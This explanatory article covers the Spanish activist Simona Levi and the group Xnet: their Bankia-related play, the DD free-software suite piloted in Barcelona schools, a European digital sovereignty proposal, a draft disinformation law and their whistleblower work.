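Levi turned the affair into a play, *Hazte banquero* ("become a banker"), which opened in July 2016, two months before the cards trial. The title came from a slogan Bankia had used to sell its shares. She built the text from the leaked emails, and Xnet calls the whistleblowers its authors. She had used the same documentary method in *Realidades avanzadas*. The bankers' own words gave the play much of its force, though Levi chose which emails the audience heard and in what order.

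Levi told The Nation that indicting bankers and politicians had proved easier than convincing the public that ordinary people had done it. Her book with Salgado, *Votar y cobrar* ("vote and get paid"), was also meant to convince the public of this. It recounts the campaign as a diary, again using the bankers' and politicians' emails and a good deal of humour.

Journalists largely accepted the group's account. The BBC called 15MpaRato "directly responsible" for Rato's trial, and The Nation presented Levi as the leader of the people who had brought him down. Both reports appeared in 2016, before either trial had reached a verdict. Rolling Stone listed her among 25 people shaping the future in 2017, and the documentary *L'escletxa* ("the crack") came out in 2021.

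## What do Levi and Xnet campaign for now?

Xnet campaigns mainly against public institutions' dependence on Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies. It wants schools and government offices to use software that anyone can inspect, and to keep their data on servers they control. Levi calls this "democratic digitalisation", and Liberties describes it as central to Xnet's work. The group also campaigns on disinformation, privacy and whistleblowing.

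### Parents against Google accounts

The campaign began in March 2019, when a group of Barcelona parents asked Xnet for help. Their children were between four and ten, Levi said in *Simona Levi, of Xnet*, an interview on the Catalan website Accent Obert. The schools wanted permission to give the children Gmail accounts and use Google's tools in class. Xnet objected in *Introducing DD* (2022) that this gave pupils' data to a private company and made the pupils captive customers from childhood.

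Xnet and the parents drew up a plan to replace these tools with free software. The Catalan education department signed an agreement accepting the plan, according to *Xnet*, a page from the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi). But Levi said at the 2025 Mozilla Festival in Barcelona that the Catalan government rejected the software Xnet then proposed, according to The Urban Activist's *She Took the Web Back at Schools*. The software was a simplified version of Moodle, a free program for running courses that most Catalan schools already had. Both accounts can be true, since a department may endorse a plan without funding it.

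During the pandemic, the Catalan authorities could improve Moodle or make it easier for schools to adopt Google Classroom, which Google offered them for free. They authorised both and let each school decide. *Platforms and digitalization of public education*, a study of Catalonia, blames a lack of public leadership and says Google played a leading role in the process. This supports Levi's complaint that institutions took the easy option.

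Barcelona City Council took up the project instead. Levi said the council had to present it as a scientific experiment because cities have no authority over education. Its first tender, in 2020, paid for only a third of the necessary development.

### How DD works

The software, called DD for "digital democratic", combines existing free programs. Moodle runs the classes, Nextcloud handles files, calendars and email, BigBlueButton provides video calls and WordPress makes websites. IsardVDI and 3iPunt, two companies that won the tender, wrote the code that makes these programs work together.

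A pupil goes to the school's web address and logs in once to use all the programs. A central register copies the school's list of pupils, teachers and groups into each program, so nobody has to enter them again. Every class automatically gets its own video room, and teachers can import courses from Google Classroom. Xnet kept the interface similar to those of commercial products so that teachers would have little to learn.

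Schools choose where to keep their data, and anyone who can read code can check what DD does with it. Few parents can do this, so most still have to trust someone else to check, though they can choose whom. Keeping a server secure and running also takes paid staff, even when the code is open. When Xnet presented the first version in February 2022, it admitted that some parts were not yet automated and others were still being tested.

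### What happened to the pilot

Barcelona City Council's *Plan for the Democratic Digitalisation of Schools* describes the pilot as a way to bring secure digital technology to every public primary and secondary school in the city. The council planned to begin with five schools, according to its *Secure and auditable free digital technology in schools*. Work started in February 2021, and a year later Xnet counted three schools in the pilot. More than 300 people and organisations had signed up for that week's training sessions.

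The number of schools eventually reached eleven. Barcelona City Council's *Suite educativa DD (Digitalización Democrática)* supports Xnet's figure by naming them all: six primary schools, four secondary or vocational schools and an adult education centre. The council also hoped to extend DD to libraries and civic centres.

Levi told The Urban Activist that Xnet was about to put out a tender for fifty more schools when a change of government after early elections halted the funding. Spanish cities vote on fixed dates, so she probably meant the Catalan government, which changed after an early election in 2024.

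DD had other difficulties besides money. In *A la zaga de Google* ("trailing behind Google"), Jacovkis, Parcerisa and Miño-Puigcercós drew on the views of politicians, activists, developers, head teachers and teachers to explain DD's rise and decline. They found that these groups had no shared idea of what technology in schools was for and tended to expect it to solve problems by itself. In the researchers' view, DD limited its potential to change teaching by imitating commercial platforms. They also saw a conflict between the slow pace of education and the immediate results that people expect of digital platforms.

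The criticism about imitation is only partly fair to Xnet, which copied familiar routines on purpose and cared more about who controlled the data than about new ways of teaching. But people are likely to compare a close imitation with the original, and Google had vastly more money for its product. Levi conceded much of this in an essay for the Catalan journal *IDEES*, writing that DD was underfunded and not yet robust enough for other regions to test it and decide whether to join.

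It is unclear how many of the eleven schools still use DD in 2026. Xnet's undated page *DD* says the pilot is "currently" running in all of them, but at the 2025 festival Levi said that the schools using it needed to move to the latest version and that the project was at a critical point. Other governments have shown interest, and Xnet has reported that the Basque Country approved a pilot inspired by DD.

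### A plan for Europe

Levi had meanwhile taken the idea to the European Parliament. In October 2020 she joined its president, David Sassoli, in a debate on internet access as a human right. The other speakers were European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, former Italian prime minister Romano Prodi and web inventor Tim Berners-Lee. Sassoli then commissioned a report from her.

Levi's *Proposal for a Sovereign and Democratic Digitalisation of Europe* (2021) starts with internet access, file storage, email and web browsers, everyday tools that large digital strategies tend to overlook. Politicians usually apply the term "digital sovereignty" to states or to Europe as a whole. Levi also applies it to individuals, arguing that they should have direct control over what they create and the data they generate.

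Her first proposal is a European public code for essential services. DD would be its "embryo", beginning with education. Governments and companies could contribute to the code, and any firm could sell services based on it. Levi argues that public money would then be spread among many European businesses instead of paying for licences from a few foreign ones.

She also wants a European consortium to develop peer-to-peer email, which would pass between users without a central provider. In her summary of the report, she says 3.9 billion people use email, about 1.5 billion of them on Gmail. Email is less centralised than she suggests, since any organisation can run its own mail server and exchange messages with Gmail. Most people use a large provider because it stores their messages, blocks spam and restores lost accounts. A peer-to-peer system would need another way to do all this, which she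 doesn't explain in her summary.

Levi wants Europe to "rescue" Firefox, the free browser run by a non-profit foundation. She says 88 per cent of its income comes from a deal with Google, its main competitor, to make Google the default search engine. This dependence is a weakness, but she doesn't say in the summary what a rescue would cost or who would run the browser afterwards.

Much of the rest concerns public purchasing. In *Democratic Digitalisation*, a road map based on the report, Xnet describes a vicious circle in which makers of open software are too small to take on large public contracts, so big companies win them and the small firms never get the work that would let them grow. Levi wants contracts split into smaller lots, which she says EU directives of 2014 already require. That overstates the law, because the main directive lets an authority keep a contract whole if it explains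 why. She makes a better point about products that companies give free to schools and hospitals. Because no money changes hands, there is no tender, and smaller competitors cannot bid.

There is little evidence that all this would work. Levi's team presented the Barcelona pilot as a successful case study showing that the proposals were feasible. But the report was ready in December 2021, two months before Xnet presented the first version of DD, with three schools taking part. The later loss of funding supports Levi's argument that such projects need lasting institutional support, but it also shows how much they depend on election results.

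The report, which the Publications Office of the EU lists, came out as a "reflection paper", not a policy Parliament had voted on. Sassoli died in January 2022, before he could present it. Levi later spoke to von der Leyen's staff and found them open to a change of direction, but complained that everything in the Commission still ran on Microsoft. She returned to the subject in a book, *Democratic Digitalisation: Digital Sovereignty for the People* (Rayo Verde, 2024).

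### Disinformation

Levi's position on disinformation follows from her older distrust of powerful institutions. In March 2019, Xnet released the first version of its study, *#FakeYou* (Xnet, 2019), and invited readers to correct it. A book followed the same year. The updated English guide, available as a free download from *#FakeYou* (Levi, 2025), is subtitled "Don't blame the people, don't blame the Internet. Blame the power." Xnet's list of her books dates the guide to 2024.

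She argues that governments, political parties, large companies and the media have always been the chief producers of disinformation, because they have the money and the reach. Laws that make online platforms responsible for false posts therefore miss the main culprits. They also give platforms a reason to delete lawful speech to avoid legal trouble. In July 2023 Xnet was among 67 signatories of ARTICLE 19's *Statement on arbitrary blocking under the DSA Situation in France* (2023), which concerned the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

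Levi's Spanish evidence comes from the general election of June 2016. In *The fight against disinformation*, a commentary for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, she described asking the parties and Spain's Court of Audit how the parties had spent their communication budgets, which were mostly public money. She got only totals, which shows how little voters can learn about campaign spending. Her team then studied the parties' Twitter accounts and found automated followers in all of them, more than 30 per cent in some cases. Levi herself called this finding anecdotal, and fake followers don't show that the parties spread false stories.

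Xnet turned the argument into a draft law, which it summarised in *The fight against disinformation*. The law would apply to public institutions, political parties, the media, very large companies, celebrities and anyone who pays or receives money to make information more visible. They would have to check information before publishing it and show the public how they had checked it.

For the second duty, Xnet proposes a label similar to those on food. It would show readers whether a story has a source, whether its subject paid for it and whether the publisher compared the source with others. When sources conflict, it would also show whether anybody checked the facts directly. Both the person who paid to spread the information and the person who took the money would be responsible for the label's accuracy, with strong penalties for breaking the rules.

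The main difficulty is enforcement, because some body would have to decide whether a newspaper checked a story well enough and would have the power to punish it. If the government appoints that body, the law gives new power over the press to one of the institutions that Levi accuses of lying most. Xnet answers that it doesn't want a "Ministry of Truth". The law would apply to how publishers checked a story, not whether it was true, and it would allow honest mistakes, as the Spanish constitution's protection of "truthful" information already does. This reduces the danger, but officials hostile to a newspaper could still call its checks inadequate.

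The draft would also cover people with little power, such as an activist who paid a few euros to promote a post, and it might cover a small news site funded by advertising. Xnet cites Spanish rulings that a vague reference to unidentified sources doesn't satisfy the duty to verify. Journalists working from anonymous leaks such as the Blesa emails could meet that standard by authenticating the documents, but a label that gave too much detail about how they did so might expose the source.

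Readers may also not use the labels. Levi cites a survey of 2,000 people in Spain in which six in ten said they could recognise false news, but 86 per cent failed when tested. Only 5.8 per cent said they checked information. She blames the lack of proper checking tools, which labels would provide, but people who seldom check may not read labels either.

### Artificial intelligence and personal data

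Xnet lists AI among its fields of work, but Levi has mostly treated it as secondary to the everyday tools she wants to replace. In its road map, the group describes AI as one of the large projects that dominate discussion while people overlook email and file storage. Levi was more enthusiastic in a debate called "The algorithm against life" at Fira Literal, a Barcelona book fair. According to Accent Obert's *Speaking badly of the internet is forbidden at Xnet* (2025), she said that recent advances, above all AI, give people the power to build their own digital systems.

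Neither statement deals with automated decisions in public administration, such as using software to assess benefit claims. Levi's general rule that the public must be able to audit any program an institution uses would presumably cover them. Under that rule, institutions also could not use many of the leading AI models, because their makers keep the workings secret.

Xnet has made two complaints to the European Commission about how Spain applied the EU's data-protection law. In one, it argued that Spain had failed to enforce the rule that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need, and in the other, that Spain had failed to reconcile privacy with freedom of expression and information. Xnet's *Who we are* also lists among the group's achievements a fine of more than €1 million on the Chamber of Commerce for misusing the data of millions of self-employed people.

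### Whistleblowers after the Rato case

The mailbox that received the Blesa emails became Xnet's model for public bodies. In November 2015 Barcelona City Council created an office for transparency, with advice from a citizens' anti-corruption group that Xnet coordinated. In 2017 the city opened an anonymous mailbox for reports of corruption, which Xnet calls the first secure and anonymous channel of its kind in a public institution.

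Unlike XnetLeaks, the official mailbox delivers reports to the institution they concern. The council has the files and the authority to act on them, but it may also have reasons not to. Anonymity protects whistleblowers but doesn't make the investigators independent.

Xnet has also tried to influence the law. The citizens' groups it worked with drew up ten principles for protecting whistleblowers. In March 2017 Xnet attacked an anti-corruption bill in the Spanish parliament as a danger to civil rights, under the headline "STASI is Back", a reference to the East German secret police. Levi later advised the Catalan justice department on whistleblower protection. Spain passed a general whistleblower protection law in 2023, but a 2019 EU directive required it to, so Xnet's influence is hard to measure.

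### Membership of EDRi

Xnet was an observer at EDRi before becoming a full member. EDRi (2018) welcomed it and three other groups on 2 May 2018, bringing the network to 39 members in 19 countries. Xnet still introduced itself as a member on 8 September 2021, in EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2021). On 9 December EDRi announced that its board had temporarily suspended the group, and by the end of April 2023 it had published a notice that Xnet was leaving. The reasons for the suspension and departure are not clear from this chronology.

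### Teaching and advice

Since 2018 Levi has designed and co-directed a postgraduate course on technopolitics and digital rights, first at Pompeu Fabra University and now at the University of Barcelona. Her research for *#FakeYou* grew out of the course. Xnet lists her as a member of a working group on European digital sovereignty at Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation.

The same list names many other bodies that she "is and has been" advising, without separating current roles from past ones. They include the Catalan government's human rights council and the Spanish culture ministry, which consulted her on its cultural rights plan. She also sat on advisory groups for digital rights charters in Madrid and Barcelona, and has assessed funding applications for the European Commission.

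These posts show that governments want her opinion, though they may not follow it. The clearest cases of public bodies acting on Xnet's ideas are both in Barcelona, where the council opened the mailbox and paid for the first version of DD.
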